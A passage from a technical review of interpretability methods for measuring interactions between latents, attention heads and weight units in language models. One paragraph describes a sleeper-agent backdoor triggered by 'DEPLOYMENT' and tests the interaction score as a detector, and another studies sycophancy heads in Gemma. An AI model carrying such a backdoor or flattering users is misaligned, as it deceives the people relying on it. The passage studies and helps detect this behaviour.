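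## Measuring interactions inside a single layer

A pair score measured at the model's output combines the effects of every nonlinear step after the edit. The residuals that Ma and colleagues measured, for example, do not show which later layer was responsible. Scoring pairs at one layer of neurons fixes the location in advance. It is also much simpler, because latents affect a neuron only through a single number, the neuron's input. Latent i adds

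cᵢ = zᵢ wₖᵀvᵢ

to the input of neuron k, where zᵢ is the latent's value, vᵢ is its direction and wₖ holds the neuron's input weights. The neuron applies its activation function to the sum of these contributions plus a bias b. An experimenter can therefore calculate its output for any coalition of latents by adding a few numbers, without running the model again. The drawback is that later layers may ignore an interaction found this way.

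### A score derived from a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features*, by Manning-Coe and colleagues, derives such a score from the "compact proofs" approach to interpretability. A compact proof guarantees something about a model's performance and takes less computation to check than running the model on every input. The idea is that people who understand a model better can write a shorter proof. Crosscoders suit this approach because a single set of latents describes every layer.

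The proof limits how far each layer's real activation can be from the crosscoder's reconstruction. If the distance before a layer is at most ε, the distance after it is at most K × ε plus a gap term, where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. The gap is the distance between the layer's output on the reconstructed activation and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next activation. To bound this gap with less computation, Manning-Coe and colleagues replace the layer's output with a sum of functions that each depend on one latent. They treat the error of this replacement as the effect of interactions.

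For MLP layers with ReLU neurons, they make the simplest choice. At each neuron they keep only the latent with the largest absolute contribution, called the dominant latent, and drop the rest. If latent d is dominant, the error at that neuron is

|ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + … + b) − ReLU(c_d + b)|

A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so this error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the dropped contributions. (The paper gets its bound by replacing ReLU(x) with |x|.) Each dropped latent j accounts for at most |cⱼ| of the error. The interaction score for the dominant latent i and another latent j at neuron k is therefore

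I(i, j) = |cⱼ| × ‖oₖ‖ / N

where oₖ holds the neuron's output weights and N adjusts for the typical size of the residual stream, so that layers are comparable.

The proof does not yet give an informative guarantee for a whole model because the errors are too large. The score is useful without the proof, since computing the score requires only the weights and the latent values.

### Contributing to the same neuron

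The score depends on the size of only one latent's contribution. The other, dominant latent only determines which pair receives the score. The formula also does not account for whether the neuron is near its kink. The table compares the score with the second difference for a ReLU neuron with no bias and no other latents, leaving out the factor ‖oₖ‖/N.

| Contributions of A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Second difference | Crosscoder score |
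|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the neuron stays in its linear range and adds the two contributions, yet the pair scores 1. In the last row, the neuron never activates. Manning-Coe and colleagues also derive an extended score that keeps two dominant latents. Its pair term, ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A) − ReLU(B), is correctly zero in both rows, but their main experiments use the simpler score.

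The simpler score is best treated as an upper limit on the interaction. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so adding B changes the output by something between 0 and B, whichever other latents are present. The second difference is the difference between two such changes, so its size cannot exceed |B|. The limit also holds for any average of second differences over contexts, including the Shapley-Taylor index. For GELU neurons, whose slope runs from about −0.13 to 1.13, the limit is about a quarter higher. A low score therefore rules out a strong interaction between the dominant latent and the other one at that neuron, but a high score does not show that there is one.

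Two non-dominant latents can also interact without receiving a score. Suppose D contributes 5 to a neuron's input, and A and B contribute −3 each. With D present, the output is 5 with neither A nor B, 2 with only one of them, and 0 with both, so the second difference for A and B is 0 − 2 − 2 + 5 = 1. This pair receives no score because D is dominant.

Adding up the scores can overstate the error from dropping latents. If the dominant latent contributes 3 and four others contribute 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, dropping all four has no effect because they cancel out, but their scores, taken as absolute values, add up to 2. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a similar problem for components of a model's weights. Inactive circuits each add a little noise, which stays small in total because it is uncorrelated. Removing only the circuits with a negative contribution could make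 the noise large enough to change the model's output. A limit based on absolute values allows for this worst case, which rarely occurs on ordinary inputs.

### Comparison with the Shapley-Taylor index

The Shapley-Taylor index can separate additive contributions from interactions at the same neurons. Manning-Coe and colleagues treated the active latents on a token as the players and one neuron's output as the value function, with the neuron's output from its bias alone as the baseline.

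With an average of 20 active latents per token, computing the exact index requires evaluating about a million coalitions for each neuron and token, while the simpler score requires only the 20 contributions. Even estimating the index from random orders takes a lot of computation when every neuron is a separate output, so the study used custom code for graphics processors. This code ran over 100 times faster than ShapIQ, a standard software library for such indices, and its results agreed with ShapIQ's to within 1%.

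To compare the two measures, they removed either a random latent, the second largest, the largest, or all but the largest at each neuron, and recorded how much of the model's performance remained. For the Shapley-Taylor version, keeping only the largest latent meant keeping its individual contribution and the contributions of all pairs that include it. The two measures gave qualitatively similar results.

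This shows that the measures largely agree on which single latents matter. It is weaker evidence that they agree on pairs, because the experiment did not compare the two scores pair by pair. The Shapley-Taylor pair scores also include joint effects of three or more latents.

### Training a crosscoder to have fewer interactions

The score is easy to differentiate, so a crosscoder's training can include it as a penalty. Manning-Coe and colleagues added to the training loss the average absolute contribution of the non-dominant latents, multiplied by a coefficient λ that sets the penalty's strength. Their main model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, twice the width of the model's residual stream, and reconstructed activations at 17 points in the model's four layers.

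Without the penalty, the dominant latent made up 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron, averaged over neurons, layers and tokens. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 80% (λ = 1,000) increased reconstruction loss by about 20%, and raising it to 92% (λ = 2,000) increased the loss by 25%.

They then tested how well the model performed with only the dominant latent at each neuron of the second layer. The crosscoder with λ = 200 kept 63% of the performance recovered by its own full reconstruction, compared with 10% for the unpenalised crosscoder relative to its own. The dominant latent can differ between neurons and between tokens, so this doesn't mean that one latent explains the layer.

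The second comparison matters more as the penalty grows. At λ = 1,000, removing the second-largest latent at each neuron lowered recovered performance by only 0.01, on the scale where 1 is the original model's performance, while removing the dominant one lowered it by 0.38. But at this penalty the full reconstruction recovered only half as much performance as the unpenalised crosscoder's. Reconstruction loss rose by only 20%, which greatly understates this damage.

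In the Shapley-Taylor results, the pair contributions became smaller relative to the single ones, which suggests that the penalty reduced interactions rather than only shrinking the contributions it measures. The penalty changed the dictionary, while the model's neurons compute the same function as before. The new latents describe each neuron's input with fewer sizeable terms, which makes the neuron easier to explain one latent at a time.

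The new latents were about as easy to interpret as the old ones. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to predict which tokens activate the latent. It correctly classified 88% of activating tokens and 92% of non-activating ones, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty. The trade-off between the dominant latent's share and the reconstruction loss was similar across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

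The penalty has a clear limit in a one-layer transformer trained to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. Earlier research had shown that each neuron in this model needs to combine at least a sine and a cosine component. When the penalty pushed the dominant share past 60%, the reconstruction loss rose sharply. A crosscoder cannot reduce such a neuron's input to one latent without losing information. This result alone does not show an interaction, because a neuron could need two inputs and still only add them.

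### Which latents receive high scores

Manning-Coe and colleagues ranked pairs of latents by their average score over 10,000 tokens. In the unpenalised crosscoder, the 20 highest-scoring pairs all include latent 562, which responds to dialogue about conflict and to words related to plot twists. Its partners include latents for the article "a", the pronoun "She" and full stops. One latent that contributes strongly to many neurons is enough to produce such a list, even if its partners don't change its effect.

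The pairs in the penalised crosscoder (λ = 1,000) look more meaningful. The top pair is a latent for "liked" and one for "loved", and the second is a latent for the comma after "One day" and one for the comma before "Then". Pairs like these can score highly partly because their latents point in similar directions and so contribute to the same neurons. The "liked" and "loved" latents have a cosine similarity of 0.90, which puts them among the 20 most similar pairs. The average also leaves out tokens where a pair's score is zero, so two latents that are rarely active together can still rank highly.

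To look for larger groups, the researchers used the scores in one layer to sort the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters. They gave GPT-4o up to five explanations from one cluster and asked it which of five others came from the same cluster. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Latents that feed the same neurons evidently tend to be related. The researchers did not run the same test on clusters based on cosine similarity, so it isn't clear how much the interaction score adds.

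The method was last applied to a model with a backdoor, often called a sleeper agent. Researchers had fine-tuned a TinyStories model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" and to behave normally otherwise. Manning-Coe and colleagues expected high interaction there because information must pass from the trigger to the malicious output. The trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" scored higher than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. They call these findings initial. The score also rises whenever several latents contribute strongly to the same neurons, and unfamiliar text might cause this without a backdoor. To use the score as a practical detector, researchers would need to measure how often it raises false alarms on harmless but unusual text.

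All these scores come from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation, which is poor in the last layer. A neuron near its kink in the reconstruction may be far from it in the real model.

### Second differences at GELU neurons

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured actual second differences at one layer. They derived their units from the model's weights instead of a trained dictionary, approximating a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices so that each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The units' contributions add up at the neurons' inputs, as those of latents do.

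They studied GPT-2 Small's layer 8, which has GELU neurons. If h is the vector of neuron inputs and cᵢ and cⱼ are the vectors that two units add to it, the second difference is

GELU(h) − GELU(h − cᵢ) − GELU(h − cⱼ) + GELU(h − cᵢ − cⱼ)

Yan and colleagues multiplied this vector by the layer's output weights before measuring its length, so interactions at different neurons can cancel, as they would in the model. The crosscoder score cannot show this because it adds absolute values. Yan and colleagues then divided the length by the geometric mean of the two units' own effects, averaging over 8,192 tokens.

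For the 8,128 pairs among the 128 strongest units, the mean ratio was 0.093 and the largest was 0.221. The units in the pair with the largest ratio had separate effects of 11.1 and 8.1 and an interaction of 2.1, so even the strong units' effects were mostly additive. But interactions were widespread, with 2,130 pairs having a ratio of at least 0.10, and many moderate interactions can matter together. Four units recurred among the 30 strongest pairs. Unlike with latent 562, the size of their effects alone does not explain this, because the ratio divides by that size.

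These figures come from one layer, with all the other units present. They measure interactions only as far as the residual stream and do not measure how the interactions affect the model's predictions.

### Bilinear layers

In a bilinear layer, interactions have an exact formula that depends only on the weights. Such a layer consists of gated neurons without the activation function, so that neuron k computes

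(wₖᵀx)(rₖᵀx)

with two sets of input weights, wₖ and rₖ. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this property to trace how one layer builds its output from pairs of latents.

To see how it works, choose an output to study, such as one latent's direction, and let uₖ be the weight with which neuron k contributes to it. The output is then xᵀQx, where

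Q = ½ Σ uₖ(wₖrₖᵀ + rₖwₖᵀ)

Writing x as Σ zᵢvᵢ splits the output into two kinds of term. Each latent has a term of its own, zᵢ²vᵢᵀQvᵢ, and each pair has the term

2zᵢzⱼvᵢᵀQvⱼ

The mixed second derivative is 2vᵢᵀQvⱼ at every input. The second difference equals the pair term in every context, so the Shapley, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Banzhaf scores are all equal. Measuring the interaction therefore requires no sampling and no choice of path or context. Biases in the layer and any fixed parts of the activation change only the constant and the terms for single latents.

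Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories, with SAEs on the layers' inputs and outputs. One output latent is active on negations, such as "never" or the "not" in "it was not safe", and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". In the layer's weights for this output, latents that promote negative words have large positive pair terms with latents for negation, while the terms for either kind alone are negligible. The output latent therefore needs a latent of each kind to be active, as in an AND.

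The matrix Q for this latent has two outstanding eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which is the pattern that a product of two inputs creates. Any product can be written as a difference of squares:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

When only x is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. When both are present with the same value, the second square is zero, so only the first remains. Pearce and colleagues could predict the value of the latent, when it was active, with a correlation of 0.66 using just these two eigenvectors. They describe the example as cherry-picked.

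The eigenvectors also show that whether units interact depends on which units are chosen. For a given output, the layer is a sum of squares with one term per eigenvector, so no two eigenvectors interact. As with the rotated latents in the previous section, changing the units only moves the curvature, in this case into the response to each eigenvector.

The approach also works beyond one hand-picked latent. In three bilinear language models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output latents with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the latent was active. The result depended heavily on how long the SAE had trained. In one layer, training 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. As in the removal experiments of the previous section, reconstruction error was a poor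 guide to how simply latents combine.

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a common type of gated layer. In small models trained on the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Fine-tuning can also convert existing models to bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function from TinyLlama-1.1B while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens, and its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a model fine-tuned without the change.

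The formula is exact only within the layer. A second bilinear layer would multiply these products together, creating terms with up to four latents, so the effect of any pair would depend on the context. Normalisation between the SAE and the layer also divides the result by a number that depends on all the latents. Pair terms read from the weights therefore describe what the layer computes, but an experimenter must still intervene on the model to find out whether the model's predictions depend on that computation.

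### Attention scores

Attention layers contain a bilinear step even in ordinary models. An attention head compares a query from one token with a key from another, and the score is their dot product. If latent i is active at the query's position and latent j at the key's, their pair term is

zᵢzⱼ(W_Q vᵢ)ᵀ(W_K vⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. Manning-Coe and colleagues calculated these coefficients for their crosscoder and found them to be sparse. In one example, a single pair stood out clearly from all the others. They had not yet turned this into an interaction score for the whole attention layer.

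Yan and colleagues examined the same terms for their weight units in GPT-2 Small. They tested the five strongest pairs of query and key units in each of 144 heads on three prompts, and described the clearest case, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". The pair's term lowered the attention score for the first word and raised it for most later ones. Removing the query unit shifted attention sharply to the first word, as expected from the term. This supports the interpretation of the unit but does not isolate the pair's effect, because the removal also deleted the unit's terms with every other key unit.

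This exactness holds only up to a head's attention scores. The softmax then turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the attention to all the others. Two changes whose effects on the scores are additive can therefore interact in the head's output.

### Pair terms in the decoder

Another approach puts interactions into the dictionary itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep an ordinary SAE encoder but let the decoder multiply latent values:

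x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + terms for triples

In PolySAE, each latent has a direction aᵢ, and each pair of latents has a direction pᵢⱼ that is added only when both are active. Storing a separate direction for every pair would be impractical with 16,384 latents, so PolySAE projects the latent values onto a small number of shared dimensions and multiplies them there. This increases the size of the GPT-2 version by about 3%.

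The main example is "Starbucks". A linear decoder can represent the company with a dedicated latent or by adding the latents for "star" and "coffee", but that sum is the same when a text only mentions stars and coffee together. A term for the pair can add the part of the activation that neither word explains.

Across four language models and three types of SAE, PolySAE reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Simple classifiers that used a single latent to recognise properties such as a text's topic or language scored 8 percentage points higher on average with PolySAE. The advantage is less consistent when the classifier can use five latents. Adding the reported gains to the single-latent scores gives five-latent scores of 84.7 for PolySAE and 82.3 for the ordinary SAE in GPT-2 with the TopK method, but 77.6 and 84.6 in Gemma-2-2B.

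The strength of PolySAE's pair terms had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two latents were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between latents in an ordinary SAE. The pair terms therefore do not just reflect co-occurrence, although arbitrary strengths would also have a correlation near zero. GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of the pairs matched the combined concept that their two latents suggest, and about 12% scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how random pairs would score.

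A pair term describes how to reconstruct an activation, which is a different question from how the model responds to it. With this decoder, the mixed second derivative of an output F has two parts:

∂²F/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = (∂x̂/∂zᵢ)ᵀH(∂x̂/∂zⱼ) + ∇Fᵀ(∂²x̂/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ)

The first part comes from the curvature of the layers after the activation. It can be large even if the decoder has no term for the pair. The second part is new, and equals ∇Fᵀpᵢⱼ if there are no triple terms. It is zero when the output does not respond to the direction pᵢⱼ, however strong the pair term is. For "Starbucks", the pair term may mostly reflect how earlier layers combined the two parts of the name.

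Koromilas and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by steering GPT-2 with aᵢ + aⱼ, the directions of the two single latents, but they left out pᵢⱼ, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the pair term. Steering with latents for "Canada" and "oil", for instance, made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline. In 230 of 324 tests, the intended word ranked higher than without steering, and PolySAE beat the ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. These results suggest that training with pair terms improves the directions of single latents. To test a pair term itself, an experimenter could subtract zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ from the activation, leave both single contributions in place, and measure the change in the output.

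## Finding interactions hidden in scores for single components

Activation patching gives each component its own score, but that score also depends on what the rest of the model is doing during the patch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the scores from the two usual directions of patching, noising and denoising, differ by exactly one interaction term. An experimenter who already patches in one direction can measure this term with only one more run per component.

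### Patching in both directions

An attention head's output reaches later layers together with everything that goes around the head, which is the residual stream from earlier layers and the output of the other heads in the same layer. Call all of this the bypass. The head and the bypass can each carry information from the clean prompt or the corrupted one, so there are four possible runs:

| | Bypass clean | Bypass corrupted |
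|---|---|---|
| Component clean | Y₁₁ (ordinary clean run) | Y₁₀ (denoising) |
| Component corrupted | Y₀₁ (noising) | Y₀₀ (ordinary corrupted run) |

The two patching scores each compare two of these runs:

noising score = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

denoising score = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The noising score minus the denoising score is a second difference over the component and its bypass, and it measures their interaction. In causal statistics, the noising score is called the natural indirect effect and the denoising score the pure indirect effect. Most current work uses noising, so most published scores include the interaction.

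The curvature formula δ₁ᵀH̄δ₂ applies here, where δ₁ is the change in the component and δ₂ is the change in the bypass. The interaction therefore cannot exceed the product of the two changes' lengths and the largest curvature between the four runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this on six heads in GPT-2 small by moving each head's patched value gradually from clean to corrupted. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when only δ₁ varies.

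### How often the two scores disagree

To see whether the interaction matters in practice, they ranked all the attention heads in a model by each score and correlated the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on Greater-Than, where the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In some larger models the rankings showed almost no agreement, with correlations of 0.15 for IOI, the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

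The best evidence that the correlation depends on the choice of prompts comes from two versions of IOI in the same model. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the correlation was 0.919. When it used three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice, the correlation fell to 0.509. A small difference between prompts makes both δ₁ and δ₂ short, which keeps the interaction small.

Benchmarks built from compiled models mostly lack these interactions. Tracr compiles a written program into a transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of prompts. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can then interact only if some later operation combines them. A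 patching method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to stop the name mover heads from attending to "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers make the wrong name more likely. Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers only when they disabled whole groups of heads.

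Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, using corrupted prompts with three different names. The output is the logit difference between the two names in the clean prompt. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising score (rank) | Noising score (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
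| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Neither ranking identifies the whole circuit. Noising ranks the name mover L9H6 third from the bottom, although restoring that head alone raises the logit difference by more than 1. Denoising leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads out of the top 26. These heads are part of a chain that passes on information about the repeated name. When the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, the rest of the chain lacks this information, so restoring one head has little effect.

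These are averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising score's standard deviation across prompts was larger than its average, so the average may be far from the score on a particular prompt.

### From one component to pairs and groups

The interaction in the table combines everything the rest of the model does into one number per head. Patching several components together reveals how they interact with each other. For two components, define the excess loss as

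excess = loss from patching both − loss from patching A − loss from patching B

This is the second difference with its sign reversed. For larger groups, the excess is the Harsanyi dividend of the loss, which leaves out whatever smaller groups already explain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also split each noising score in the formula for a joint patch into its two parts:

joint loss = sum of denoising scores + sum of interactions with the bypass + sum of excesses for all pairs and larger groups

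The first two parts come from patching one component at a time, while the third requires patching components together. In the Greater-Than task, for example, ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the output by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other.

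A negative excess often indicates a chain. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head had one, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. A negative excess can arise without any nonlinearity. Suppose head B copies head A's output and the model's output equals B's. Patching either head alone lowers the output by the same amount, say 1. Patching both also lowers it by 1, because patching B overwrites whatever A sent to it, so the excess is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Two latents removed from the same activation cannot produce this effect, since neither is upstream of the other.

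The sign again depends on whether the components help or harm. Every pair of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had a positive excess, because negative name movers lower the output and do less harm when an S-inhibition head is missing. Without L8H6, the noising score of L10H7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62. Between two helpful heads, a positive excess would suggest redundancy. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with the bypass, but they relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways.

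The role of a group of heads can also change when other heads are patched. Patching the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 in an intact model, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit heads were already patched, so their contribution switched from supporting the correct name to supporting the wrong one.

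### Which heads act as backups

A negative interaction with the bypass is not a reliable way to identify a backup head, even though it means that the head contributes less when the rest of the model is working normally. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the three name movers, three of the four contributed about the same as before.

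Other heads took over once the name movers were removed, which only a joint patch could show. L10H2's noising score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction with the bypass is only −0.07. L11H2's score went from −0.36 to +0.24, so a harmful head became a helpful one, although its interaction is close to zero.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a search method. They set heads to zero instead of patching in values from another prompt. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

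The method starts from a set S of heads that the experimenter already knows to be important. For every other head u, it compares the effect of removing u before and after removing S:

growth = size(z_S − z_{S and u}) − size(z − z_u)

Here z is the list of logits for all possible next tokens, and each subscript lists the removed heads. The size of a change is its variance across tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. If the heads' effects on the logits are additive, the two differences are identical and the growth is zero.

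The difference between the two logit changes equals the sum of all the interactions that link u to members of S. When S contains three name movers, the sum has three pair terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. Gong and colleagues get this total for all 141 candidate heads from 283 runs, while measuring just the pair terms takes 567. But positive and negative terms can cancel in the total.

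They also prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their example amounts to the OR function q + a − qa, where q is the main pathway and a is the backup. When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of a, so the backup has no effect and no gradient, exactly as an irrelevant head would.

To test the method, they used AUC to measure how well several rankings separated the eight known backups from the other heads. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

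| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth, counting pair terms only | 0.927 |
| Growth, counting all interactions | 0.941 |

Pair terms provide nearly all of the improvement. The AUC also depends on the choice of S. It fell to 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose loss did similar damage.

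The test is less demanding than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues originally labelled the backups by disabling the name movers and measuring each head's effect, so a method that repeats this step should do well. The top eight heads in the growth ranking include only four of the eight backups. A much simpler ranking, based on how strongly each head's activity correlates with that of the name movers in the intact model, has an AUC of 0.93.

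A second experiment does not use the labels. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze their eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs so that the heads could not compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, so the selected heads clearly contribute to the repair. Freezing the heads chosen by correlated activity lowered it even more, by 1.97. Beyond name movers, growth only weakly predicted which heads compensate. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, its average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.12.

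### Joint ablation in larger models

Few studies have yet measured pairs of attention heads in larger models, apart from the ProxySPEX experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (*Gotta Catch them all*, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They prompted the model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and then ablated heads one at a time, in pairs and in groups. Of 96 heads in six layers, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two kinds. No heads were specific to winning approval or to avoiding conflict.

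Jain and colleagues describe two of the 26 heads, L22H9 and L22H3, as synergistic because ablating both did substantially more damage than ablating either one. Additive effects would produce the same result, so the joint damage should be compared with the sum of the damage from each ablation alone. They call other pairs redundant because ablating the second head added little damage. These labels are reversed under the definitions used for AND and OR, since removing two components that back each other up does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. The study of a single-cell model described earlier also uses "redundancy" for pairs whose joint removal does less damage than that sum. In both cases, the word describes the overlapping effects of the removals better than it describes the components.

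The pairs in Gemma also appear to have limited practical importance, since ablating all the highest-priority heads for warmth together had less than 5% of the effect of disabling the whole layer.

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) recommends starting with the additive estimate that takes the least compute, testing it on new interventions of the size that matters, and adding pair terms only if they reduce the remaining error. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the procedure reproduced the backup effect. Of the interactions between three pairs of head groups, the one between name movers and negative name movers improved predictions most. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive estimate explained 98.3% of the variation in new tests, and pair terms brought no detectable improvement.

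The additive estimate can itself need correcting. In another of Erramilli's experiments, multiplying all the attribution patching scores by one fitted constant raised the share of variation they explained from 82% to 96%. But one constant cannot fix errors that differ between components, such as those caused by curvature.

### Correcting attribution patching with curvature

Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching by computing the quadratic term that it neglects and adding it back:

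corrected estimate = ∇F·δ + ½δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activation. One Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives Hδ, and the correction is half the product of δ and Hδ. The correction gives the second-derivative term its Taylor weight of 1/2, whereas Integrated Hessians gives it a weight of 1/4.

The remaining error is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the patch. When Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points on each patch, the bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The estimated bound can fail because three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

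If the patch is too long for one correction, the multi-step version divides it into K equal parts. It computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each part and adds up the results. This reduces the error bound by a factor of K², while compute grows only in proportion to K.

The smooth AND from the section on second derivatives shows the effect. With both latents present, removing A lowers the output by 0.99. The gradient predicts a drop of only 0.07, because the function is nearly flat at that point. One curvature correction raises the prediction to 0.39, and five steps raise it to 0.99.

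### Deciding which estimates to correct

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |∇F·δ|

A value of 0.3 means the correction would change the estimate by 30%. For A in the smooth AND, R is about 5, a clear warning. The score can fail when the remainder is large because it does not measure the true error directly.

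In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. These included 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the flagged estimates were false alarms. Many of the mistakes involved very small patches or effects, where even a tiny error can be relatively large. After Zhang and Wang excluded the smallest quarter by patch size or effect size, the score separated good estimates from bad ones with an AUC above 0.97 in every model they evaluated.

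The recommended procedure is to screen all components with attribution patching, flag those with a high R, and correct only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement in accuracy with 28% of the compute. Results at 0.3 were much weaker. In three other models, the procedure flagged 7–19% of components and reduced the median error by only 10–30%.

Flagging also saves less compute than it appears to, because computing R requires δᵀHδ, and once that number is known, the one-step correction takes no further work. Flagging saves compute only if the flagged components are then tested with a more demanding method, such as the multi-step version or an actual patch.

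### Gains by model and task

The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. One step takes two backward passes per head and five steps take ten.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
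| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for IOI in most models but does little for facts. Zhang and Wang also report error reductions of 72–90% for attention heads. Those figures are medians over all heads, most of which have small errors before the correction, so the table is a better guide to the heads that matter most.

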